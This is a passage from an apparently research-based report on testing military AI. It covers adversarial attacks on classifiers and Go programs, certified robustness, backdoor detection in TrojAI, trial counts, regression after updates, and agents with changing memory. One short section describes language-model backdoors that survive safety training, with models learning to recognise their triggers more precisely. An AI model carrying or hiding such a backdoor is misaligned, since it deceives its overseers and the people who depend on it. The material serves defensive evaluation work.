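Testers usually cannot calculate W, because they would have to try every image in every set *B*(*x*), but they can put limits on it. A successful attack gives a lower limit, and a proof that no permitted change will alter a label gives an upper one. Suppose the classifier labels 933 of 1,000 images correctly and attackers change 400 of those labels. W is then at least 46.7 per cent on these images. If a proof covers 300 of the correct labels, W is at most 70 per cent. A failed attack proves very little, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

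The attack success rate, the share of attempts that cause the intended error, means little unless testers also state the attackers' budget and knowledge. The budget covers what attackers may change, how much computing they may use and how many attempts they may make. Attackers with white-box access know the model's parameters. Those with grey-box access can run the model on any input but cannot see inside it, and those with black-box access know still less. A useful result for the classifier might be that attackers with grey-box access and a week of computing made it label 200 of 500 military vehicles as civilian by painting a tenth of each roof.

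Shipp and colleagues, writing for a working group of US defence and intelligence organisations, call for a uniform budget so that testers can compare results. They also want random samples and statistical tests instead of single striking examples, partly because some classes are easier to attack than others. One truck photograph that fools the classifier shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

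An attack that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous if the opponent can repeat it. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 per cent, 20 attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. Shipp and colleagues note that in some fields, such as cyber defence, one rare, catastrophic success may matter more than any percentage. An air base could more easily tolerate missing a few trucks than missing one missile launcher.

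How much testers can find out also depends on what the supplier hands over. Smith and colleagues rate the trained model, the training data and the evaluation data as critical for assessing adversarial attacks, meaning that testers cannot assess them satisfactorily without this material. A ministry that buys the classifier as a sealed product can attack it only by giving it inputs and observing its outputs, so its tests may understate what an opponent could do with a stolen copy.

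### Defences that failed against tailored attacks

Developers who test a defence only against existing attacks can easily overrate it. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error fastest. A defence can make the gradient useless, for example by adding a random or abrupt step before the classifier. These attacks then fail, but the images that fool the classifier still exist.

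In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences newly accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, by replacing the step that obscured the gradient with a smooth approximation or by averaging over the defence's randomness.

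Their work made adaptive evaluation the expected standard. In an adaptive evaluation, attackers know the defence and tailor their attacks to it. This is hard to do well, particularly for people testing their own defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen published defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive evaluations. A developer's claim to have tried adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless an independent team has also tested it. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen as instructive cases, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail.

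### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether excellent average performance protects a system from attack, because the best programs play far better than any human and an opponent can only place stones or pass. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. The amount of search is the number of visits, which is roughly how many positions KataGo examines per move.

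Wang and colleagues trained a second program in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, with grey-box access. Their first attacker used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which lost the game under the computer rules used. Because a Go player might dismiss this as a quirk of the rules, the team then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

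They then trained a new attacker against the protected version. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best humans. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games against an unprotected KataGo at ten million visits per move, a search that takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training this attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

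The attacker lost to human amateurs, so it was exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

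KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the retrained networks at 32 visits. After further training against the new networks, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of the others was to train KataGo and an attacker against each other over nine rounds. The other was to build a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was causing the weakness. The table gives results from both teams.

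| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97 |
| None | Ring | 10 million | 72 |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47 |
| Same, December 2023 | New attack that induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91 |
| Same, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65 |
| Same, May 2024 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56 |
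| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4 |
| Different type of network | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78 |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because KataGo's search and the attackers' computing varied. The effect of search is clearest for the new attacker trained after the nine rounds, which won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits and 4 per cent when it used 4,096. A tester who had tried only this attacker at the higher setting might have concluded that the defence worked. But the last attacker from the rounds won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits, after training with about a quarter of the computing used to train its victim.

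The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks, and Tseng and colleagues found that protecting KataGo against any one fixed attack took little computing. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but in the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence.

These attackers had unlimited practice against an exact copy of their target, which military opponents will seldom have. The ring attacker won only 6.1 per cent of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, having practised against neither. Keeping a model secret therefore offers some protection, but not against an opponent who understands the weakness, since the human expert beat Leela Zero with the same trick.

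### Randomized smoothing

Proofs that set an upper limit on W are called certificates. A widely used way to obtain them is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). A program makes many copies of the image, adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label.

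Let *p*₁ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and *p*₂ the probability of the runner-up. The label then cannot change as long as the opponent alters the image by less than:

*r* = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. With only two labels, *p*₂ = 1 − *p*₁, so the formula becomes *r* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*₁).

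The guarantee works because the noisy copies of an image largely overlap with those of a slightly altered version, so the share of copies given each label cannot differ much between the two. In the worst case, the boundary between the labels is flat and perpendicular to the alteration. An alteration of size *d* then lowers the winning label's share from *p*₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *d*/σ), which stays above one half until *d* reaches σΦ⁻¹(*p*₁).

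Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and 99 per cent of noisy copies of a truck get the label "military". The radius is then 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. In practice, testers must estimate *p*₁ from a finite number of copies. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, they can be 99.9 per cent confident that *p*₁ is above 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius rises only to 0.95. More noise would increase the radius, but would also hide details the classifier relies on.

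A radius of 0.58 is far smaller than the changes an opponent can make with paint. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which is a distance of √3, or about 1.7. A painted patch that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.5 moves the image by 0.5 × √1,200, or about 17.3, which is 30 times the radius. Camouflage nets and new camera angles change far more pixels. The certificate is most relevant to an opponent who can make faint changes to the image data itself, for instance by breaking into the link from the camera.

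The National Academies committee quotes work on other certificates, which cover patches. They guarantee that the label will stay the same under any change inside one bounded region of the image, which is much closer to a pattern on a roof. The committee considers such methods promising, but says they have tended to apply only in restrictive cases, reduce performance and need a great deal of computing. These certificates also don't show that the original label was correct. If a backdoored classifier labels a military truck as civilian because it has a yellow square, a certificate may guarantee that wrong label.

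### GARD, SABER and TrojAI

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme to find defences that would work against more than one attack. In its announcement, DARPA (2019) criticised existing defences for protecting only against specific attacks defined in advance. DARPA's *GARD* describes attacks that need less and less knowledge of the target and increasingly withstand countermeasures.

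GARD's most tangible products are test tools. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks in scenarios that researchers can alter, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences. These tools make results repeatable, and test teams don't each have to write their own attacks. A defence that does well in Armory may still fail against an attacker who studies that defence, so the tools are a starting point for adaptive evaluation.

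DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal year 2024. DARPA's Matt Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and added noise, and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. His remark includes no success rates, and a state-of-the-art defence can still fail often. DARPA's later programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions, which GARD's tools alone cannot do.

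TrojAI, sponsored by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), gives much more detail. It began in 2020, and its final report appeared in January 2026. Test teams, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trained large numbers of clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted programs to tell them apart, and the testers ran these programs on models the researchers had never seen.

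Two approaches to detecting backdoors emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean and backdoored examples are available for comparison, but it becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that would set off a backdoor. It needs more computing but was arguably more successful in the competition.

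Programs that were good at detecting reliable backdoors did not always do well on less reliable ones. In one round on large language models, the best programs from four teams separated clean from backdoored models perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Every backdoor in that round worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The testers then tried the programs on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. Results varied widely, and the worst of the four did little better than guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the AUC by a median of less than 0.05. But an opponent who knew that unreliable backdoors can be harder to detect would have good reason to plant one.

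Clean models caused false alarms. Reese and colleagues found that models sometimes pick up "natural" trojans from shortcuts in their data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an opponent may be able to exploit these in the same way as planted triggers. A false alarm may therefore point to a real weakness, but it still takes time to investigate. If few supplied models have a backdoor, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as false military labels did in the city example.

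The teams could reduce a backdoor's effect after finding it, but nobody could be sure it was completely removed without damaging the model. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

### How practical are attacks in the field?

Much of the research may exaggerate the danger to military systems. In 2023, the National Academies committee found that existing studies consider attacks that need unimpeded access to the model. It judged these attacks unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems, given the protections around them. The committee considers cyber intrusion the most likely way in, and therefore makes strong cyber defence the first line of protection. An intruder who can already alter the system's software or output may not need a specially designed paint pattern.

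Physical conditions also make attacks harder. An attacker can control every pixel of a digital image, but a pattern on a truck has to work from different heights and angles and through dust. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued that such changes in viewing conditions defeat most attacks. They photographed altered images from various distances and angles, and a neural network classified most of the photographs correctly.

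Attackers soon allowed for changes of viewpoint. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier they targeted labelled it a speed limit sign in all the laboratory images and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. This weakens the claim that physical attacks fail outside the laboratory. It does not show how well they would work in war, because the team had full knowledge of the classifier and tested a flat sign at close range on a clear road.

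When announcing GARD, DARPA suggested that a self-driving car would accelerate through such a sign. Whether it would depends on the rest of the car, which might also use a map or detect crossing traffic. Similarly, a tracker that follows a truck over hundreds of frames may recover from an attack that works in a fifth of them. Testers have to attack the whole system to find out what an attack would cause.

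The committee qualifies its reassuring finding. An attack that an opponent develops on an accessible model can also work against a secret one. Camouflage, concealment and decoys require no access to the model. Poisoned public data can enter a system before any military network protects that system. The finding also assumes that the protections hold, but an opponent may capture an aircraft with the model on board.

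The committee also criticises the evidence on defences. It says that researchers test on benchmark datasets that do not adequately simulate operational attacks, that defences against known attacks do not work against new ones, and that greater robustness often seems to reduce ordinary performance. It recommends that the Air Force measure this trade-off under operational conditions. It also suggests considering "battle reserve" models, presumably models that a force would keep hidden until a war, like reserve radar modes.

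### Robustness in 2026

Defences against backdoors have fallen further behind as models have grown. Reese and colleagues say that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest language models, whose triggers can be abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. TrojAI did not evaluate advanced reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters, so its detection scores don't show how well detection would work on those systems. An image classifier on an aircraft is closer to the smaller models on which detection worked best.

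Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors from language models. Reese and colleagues describe experiments in which models behaved helpfully until a trigger appeared, such as a prompt stating that the year was 2024, and then wrote code with security flaws. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. Training on adversarial inputs sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

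Newer models are not always more robust. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 5.76 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72 per cent against the later Fable 5, and 8.19 per cent against the next minor release.

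## How many trials a claim needs, and what remains of them after the system changes

The success rate of attacks on Anthropic's language models fell from one release to the next and then rose again, so a buyer who relied on an old figure could have been badly wrong about a new version. Other test results can go out of date in the same way. Test results support a claim about a system in the field only if testers ran enough trials and the system hasn't changed since.

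### The bound from trials without a failure

Suppose testers want to show that a system fails on fewer than one trial in 1,000, and they have seen no failures so far. If the trials are independent and the true probability of failure on each is *p*, the probability of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For 95 per cent confidence, testers choose *n* so that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would get through without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time:

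0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

They therefore need 2,995 trials. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. A claim that is ten times stronger needs about ten times as many trials:

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
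| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 trials to support the 1-in-1,000 claim, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. Testers have to choose the plan in advance. If they extend the test after each failure until the results support the claim, their actual confidence is below 95 per cent.

A system must be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 2,000 trials has half the failure rate the claim allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without failing. At one failure in 10,000, the chance is 74 per cent.

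If the system fails on trial 1,500, the developers will want to repair it. The 1,499 earlier successes came from the unrepaired version, so strictly the count restarts at zero.

### Why flights count and images do not

Suppose the hypothetical vehicle classifier made no serious error, such as labelling an ambulance as military, on any of its 10,000 images. If each image counts as a trial, the upper limit on the serious error rate is about one in 3,300. But the images came from only 50 flights, and images from the same flight are not independent.

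In the extreme case, all the images from a flight succeed or fail together, so each flight is a single trial. After *n* flights without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate per flight is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is 5.8 per cent for 50 flights and 45 per cent for the five snow flights. The images may provide more information than one trial per flight, but testers cannot tell how much more from a test without errors, because they need variation between flights to estimate the correlation.

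An error rate per mission is also more useful to commanders than a rate per image, because they plan missions. If a mission produces 200 independent images and the classifier makes a serious error on one image in 1,000, 18 per cent of missions will include at least one such error. For a weapon, the natural trial is an engagement, so a missile that tracks its target correctly through 500 video frames and then misses counts as one failed trial.

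At five flights a month, 2,995 flights would take 50 years, but the classifier in the earlier example had a shelf life of two and a half months. In two months the air force could make ten flights, which would show only that the failure rate is below 26 per cent.

Even flights may not be independent, since the same crews may fly over the same range all summer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to include this doubt in the calculation. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor updates a full probability distribution for the failure rate with test results. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, considers every distribution that fits them, and accepts the least favourable answer. The assessor can then see whether doubts about independence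 make much difference to the claim. The method was developed for conventional software, and it cannot make up for missing trials.

### Coverage and combinations of conditions

The trial-count formula assumes that each trial is a random draw from the conditions of use. Testers cannot sample at random from the conditions of a future war, so they also need to check which conditions they have tried. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines coverage as the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system. It lists factors such as weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly forces, and estimates that the possible combinations "could easily be in the range of billions to trillions".

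A small set of factors can produce such numbers. Fifteen factors with four possible values each give 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion combinations, and 20 such factors give about 1.1 trillion.

Combinatorial testing makes the problem smaller by covering every combination of a few factors at a time. Suppose testers vary terrain, time of day and sky, with two values for each. A full test would need eight flights, but four are enough to include every pair of values:

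| Flight | Terrain | Time | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desert | Day | Clear |
| 2 | Desert | Night | Cloudy |
| 3 | Snow | Day | Cloudy |
| 4 | Snow | Night | Clear |

Software engineers call this kind of plan a covering array. The four flights would reveal a failure that always occurs over snow at night, because flight 4 includes that pair, but they would miss one that occurs only over snow on a cloudy night.

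*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies *t*-way coverage to learned models. This is the share of all valid combinations of *t* factor values that appear in a test set at least once. With 15 factors of four values each, there are 105 pairs of factors and 16 value combinations per pair, or 1,680 combinations. Each test includes 105 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all, whereas testing every combination of all 15 factors would take about a billion tests.

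This saving depends on failures having simple causes, as they usually do in conventional software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations could find more than 90 per cent of failures. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, cite evidence that interactions of six or fewer factors trigger most software failures. But a programmer writes explicit conditions, such as "if the radar is off and the height is below 100 metres", while a trained image model may respond to a pattern across thousands of pixels, so the software studies are weak evidence about learned models. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes that other researchers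 have criticised the use of combinatorial coverage for deep learning.

The result also depends on how testers describe the conditions. They must divide continuous factors into ranges, so sun angles of 5 and 25 degrees may both count as "low sun" even if only one causes glare. Chandrasekaran and colleagues stress that the method is only as good as the testers' choice of factors and values.

High coverage is also weak evidence of reliability. At 95 per cent confidence, a single successful flight over snow at night shows only that the system fails there less than 95 per cent of the time. Coverage is better for finding gaps in the testing. If no flight took place over forest, every combination that includes forest will be missing from the table, even if the average score is high.

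The Department of Defense recommends making the most of limited flights through designed experiments, in which testers vary several factors together according to a plan, and sequential tests, in which they use earlier results to choose the next conditions. It also recommends alternating large numbers of simulated tests with small numbers of realistic ones that check the simulation. An air force could run 2,995 simulated flights cheaply, but they would support a claim only about the simulator. Suppose it then repeats 20 of them with real aircraft, and all 20 match the simulation. At 95 per cent confidence, simulation and reality could still disagree on up to 14 per cent of flights. Simulation can direct testers to likely weaknesses, but it cannot replace the live trials needed to support a claim of a very low failure rate.

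### New errors hidden by a better average

Engineers use regression testing, which means re-running old tests after changing a program, to check that what worked before still works. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically testing a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever developers change the language model, its prompts or how it retrieves documents, or make a major update to the documents.

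Engineers can often save time by re-running only the tests that a change could affect. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) draws on thirty years of research on choosing these tests and addresses systems built from separate learned modules. Choosing is harder within a single model because retraining may adjust all its parameters, so any answer could change, including answers about kinds of vehicle that nobody meant to affect.

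A comparison of average scores can hide this. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) counts negative flips, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. With *f* as the old model and *g* as the new one, the negative flip rate over *N* test cases is:

NFR = (1/*N*) × the number of cases where *f*(*x*) = *y* and *g*(*x*) ≠ *y*

Positive flips are cases where the new model corrects a mistake the old one made. The change in the error rate is the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate, so the error rate may change little even when many cases flip in each direction.

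Suppose the old classifier makes 670 errors on 10,000 images, and a retrained version corrects 420 of them but introduces 250 new ones, for a total of 500. Accuracy has risen from 93.3 to 95 per cent, but the new errors give a negative flip rate of 2.5 per cent. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides this rate by the new model's error rate to find the share of its errors that the update caused, which here is 2.5/5, or half.

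The new errors an update introduces may fall on the cases that matter most. If 50 of 10,000 test images show ambulances, and the number of those labelled correctly drops from 48 to 30, overall accuracy falls by only 0.18 percentage points. An air force that approved any version with higher overall accuracy would accept this one if gains on other images outweighed that loss.

Retraining on the old and new data together does not prevent such errors. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that this leads to a high rate of negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), flips can affect cases where the model is highly confident, as well as borderline ones. Operators' experience with the old version may then mislead them about when to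 trust the new one.

Updates can also undo resistance to attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes robustness negative flips, where an attack on an input fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one. A regression suite with only ordinary images would miss these, so testers also have to repeat the attack tests.

Forgetting is a more severe form of regression. When developers continue training on recent data alone, the training process optimises performance on those data and does nothing to preserve other skills. A classifier trained for a year on desert images may lose much of its accuracy on snow images, and the ordinary score may not show the loss. In the simplified tank example, an update that moved *a*, the weight on a vehicle's shape, from 0.7 to 0.3 would leave the desert score unchanged, but the model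 would no longer recognise tanks on paved roads.

Developers can require that an updated system still succeed at old tasks before they release it. As *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, this protects only the skills tested. The tests therefore need to include cases that are rare in service but where errors would be serious, and testers have to choose these cases before they know which ones the system will fail after the next update.

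### What it takes to carry old evidence forward

Repeating every trial after every change would make frequent updates impossible, so developers want to reuse earlier results. In the simplest case, a result still holds because nothing it depended on has changed. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) examines this approach by replaying 714 public development pipelines. It concludes that the safety of reuse depends more on a complete list of dependencies than on cryptographic signatures or the logic of the release check. For example, if developers forget to list the program that resizes the images, they can change that program and the old test result will still appear valid. Automatically adding dependencies to the lists recovered most of the lost safety.

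When the model itself has changed, testers need an argument that links the old version to the new one. Comparing their outputs gives one such link. If the new version is wrong about an image, either the old version was wrong too or the two gave different labels. Hence:

R(*g*, *U*) ≤ R(*f*, *U*) + *D*

*D* is the share of field images on which the versions disagree. Testers can measure it without knowing the right answers by running both versions on the same recordings, then send only the disagreements to analysts for labelling. But they still need many flights, even if the versions never disagree. Suppose the old version completed 2,995 flights without a serious error, and the new version gives identical labels on 299 recorded flights. The upper limits are 1 in 1,000 for the old version's failures and 1 in 100 for flights with a disagreement. Adding them gives the new version a limit of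 1.1 per cent, about eleven times the old version's, with at least 90 per cent confidence that both limits hold.

Assessors can also argue that the new version is no worse than the old. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how conservative Bayesian methods use such arguments when a new system replaces an old one, or when the same system moves to a new environment. Any doubt about this assumption can add to the doubt about the old version. Suppose an assessor has 5 per cent doubt that the old failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, and 10 per cent doubt that the new version is no worse. The total doubt about the new version could be as high as 15 per cent. More trials of the old version would reduce only the 5 per cent.

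Assessors who expect the old evidence to be partly relevant can discount it by counting each old trial as a fraction *a* of a new one. With *n*₀ old trials, *n*₁ new trials and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/(*an*₀ + *n*₁). For 2,995 old flights and 100 new ones, the limit is about 1 in 1,030 if *a* is 1, 1 in 133 if *a* is 0.1, and 1 in 33 if *a* is 0. The limit therefore varies about thirtyfold with *a*, which the test results do little to determine.

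Bayesian methods can also combine evidence from different kinds of test. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, report that their team developed such methods for contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests, and for simulation. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, explain that this is difficult in practice because different organisations run the tests, with different aims and degrees of realism, and the government may not have the developer's data.

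Another approach is to limit early use and extend it as evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on self-driving cars that ties each stage of deployment to a conservative forecast of failure-free operation. It also mentions methods for using operating data from before an update to support claims about the updated car, provided assessors can justify their assumptions about improvement. A force could stage deployment this way for peacetime surveillance flights. Staging deployment would be harder in war, when commanders may need the whole fleet at once and the enemy can change the conditions between stages.

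### Freezing, retesting and approving changes in advance

A frozen model does not change after testing, but commanders may find new uses for it. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later used against moving vehicles. Tests against buildings would not have shown how well the bomb hit moving vehicles, even if the bomb had not changed.

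Retesting each release allows the system to improve, but a full retest is rarely affordable. At 2,995 flights per release, twelve releases a year would take 35,940 flights. Testers would instead re-run tests on stored images and fly a few new missions. The stored images become a less reliable test as developers learn from the results, and 20 new flights without a failure support only an upper limit of 14 per cent on the failure rate. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a slide presentation by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), recommends building automated tests into the development process because developers retrain models increasingly often. It also advises teams to save data for later tests because their first division of the data will almost certainly be wrong.

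A third option is to approve in advance a plan that permits a limited range of changes. The US Food and Drug Administration has guidance on such plans for medical devices, which Richard and colleagues suggest as a model for military agents. A plan for the vehicle classifier might permit retraining on new desert and snow images from the same camera. It might require zero errors on a hidden set of ambulance images, a negative flip rate below 0.5 per cent in each terrain, and no increase in the success of a fixed set of attacks. Any other change, or a failure on any of these tests, would require a new decision by the fielding authority.

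Limits on the training process alone would not be enough, because D'Amour and colleagues found that even a new random seed can change how a model behaves under stress. The plan must also limit how the new version behaves in tests, and it protects only against problems those tests cover. That may be acceptable for a classifier that gives analysts leads to check, but for one that helps select targets, it is easier to defend freezing the model between releases and running new live trials for each release, even though this delays improvements.

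### Systems that keep learning in service

None of these arrangements fits a system that learns in service. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook calls this dynamic learning and says it is not yet widespread. Because the system's capabilities change as it learns, test results describe only how it performed when tested. Testers therefore also have to assess how well it adapts.

The guidebook's example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be hard to notice. Testers would have to decide whether it was appropriate and how it would affect missions across other brown terrain. A test on grass would not reveal the change, and a vehicle of the same type that had never got stuck on branches would behave differently.

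The guidebook also warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which what a system learns in service eventually replaces nearly all of its initial training. The danger is greater when everyday use covers only some of the situations the system may meet. A patrol vehicle, for example, might spend two years on quiet roads and lose what it had learned about ambushes. The problem is worse if testers cannot easily run regression tests as the system changes.

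The guidebook also treats too much caution as a risk. An opponent may learn to predict and exploit a system that never adapts, and slow or outdated tests may delay a useful system. These are reasonable objections to a blanket ban on learning in service, but they do not make the missing evidence less of a problem. The guidebook gives no trial count or numerical limit for acceptable change.

For the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), Freeman and colleagues from several universities and laboratories studied how to test continuously evolving systems. They reviewed existing practice, drew up a framework for assessing risk over a system's life, and examined combinatorial coverage and other ways to design tests. They also converted a sanitised test plan for a radar from a document into a digital model, which makes it possible to link design changes to the tests they affect.

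Freeman and colleagues found little academic research on the stages after the model test, when a program integrates, fields and maintains the system. They expect testers to return to system-level tests as models change, sometimes without first repeating extensive model tests. Seif and colleagues agree with the National Academies committee that a single pass through the test stages is no longer enough.

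The DOT&E report covers only the first year of the research and leaves case studies on real defence programs for later. It therefore offers methods and a research agenda, but no measurements of how well test results predict performance after an update. Freeman and colleagues recommended more basic research to fill the gaps.

### Agents whose memory changes

Richard and colleagues examined what happens to test evidence when the system is an AI agent in command and control, the work of directing forces and coordinating their operations. They screened 26 public documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test and evaluation practices. For each method they asked what it took for granted about the system. They also interviewed a dozen experts. The result was a list of eight assumptions in four clusters, all of which agents weaken:

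| Cluster | What established tests assume | Why agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide relevant behaviour into classes and sample them | Agents devise new actions to reach a goal |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs when they design the test | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and platforms are known before deployment | Agents may gain tools and subagents later |
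| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Variation at one step affects the next, and agents remember earlier work |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory and tools can alter behaviour without a declared change |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Agents revise their priorities as circumstances change |
| Composability | Tests of components are a reliable guide to the whole system | One agent's output becomes another's input |
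| Supervisability | An operator has the awareness, authority and time to intervene | Agents are hard to predict and can act quickly |

The stability cluster bears most directly on whether evidence lasts. Repeated trials are less informative for agents because small differences between runs can accumulate over many steps. If an agent has a 2 per cent chance at each step of departing from the path it took in an earlier run, it has only a 36 per cent chance of following the same path for 50 steps. Two military staffs could give the same planning system the same problem and receive different plans without either staff making a mistake. Testers must therefore measure how much results vary between runs before they can recognise a real change. Richard and colleagues cite a study which found that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the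 normal variation between runs.

A hypothetical agent that maintains a picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group illustrates the problem of ageing evidence. The agent carries its memory from one watch to the next so that the incoming officer receives an up-to-date picture. But it also passes on its own inferences from past observations without marking them as such. The officer may then mistake a guess about a submarine's position for a confirmed sighting. The inferences also influence what the agent does next, although they were not in its memory during the original test.

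The agent's memory has changed, but its software and version number have not, so current practice gives nobody a reason to test it again. Even a complete record of software versions would not show the change. Freezing the memory would preserve the tested configuration, but it would stop the agent from carrying forward an updated picture of the situation, which is the memory's purpose.

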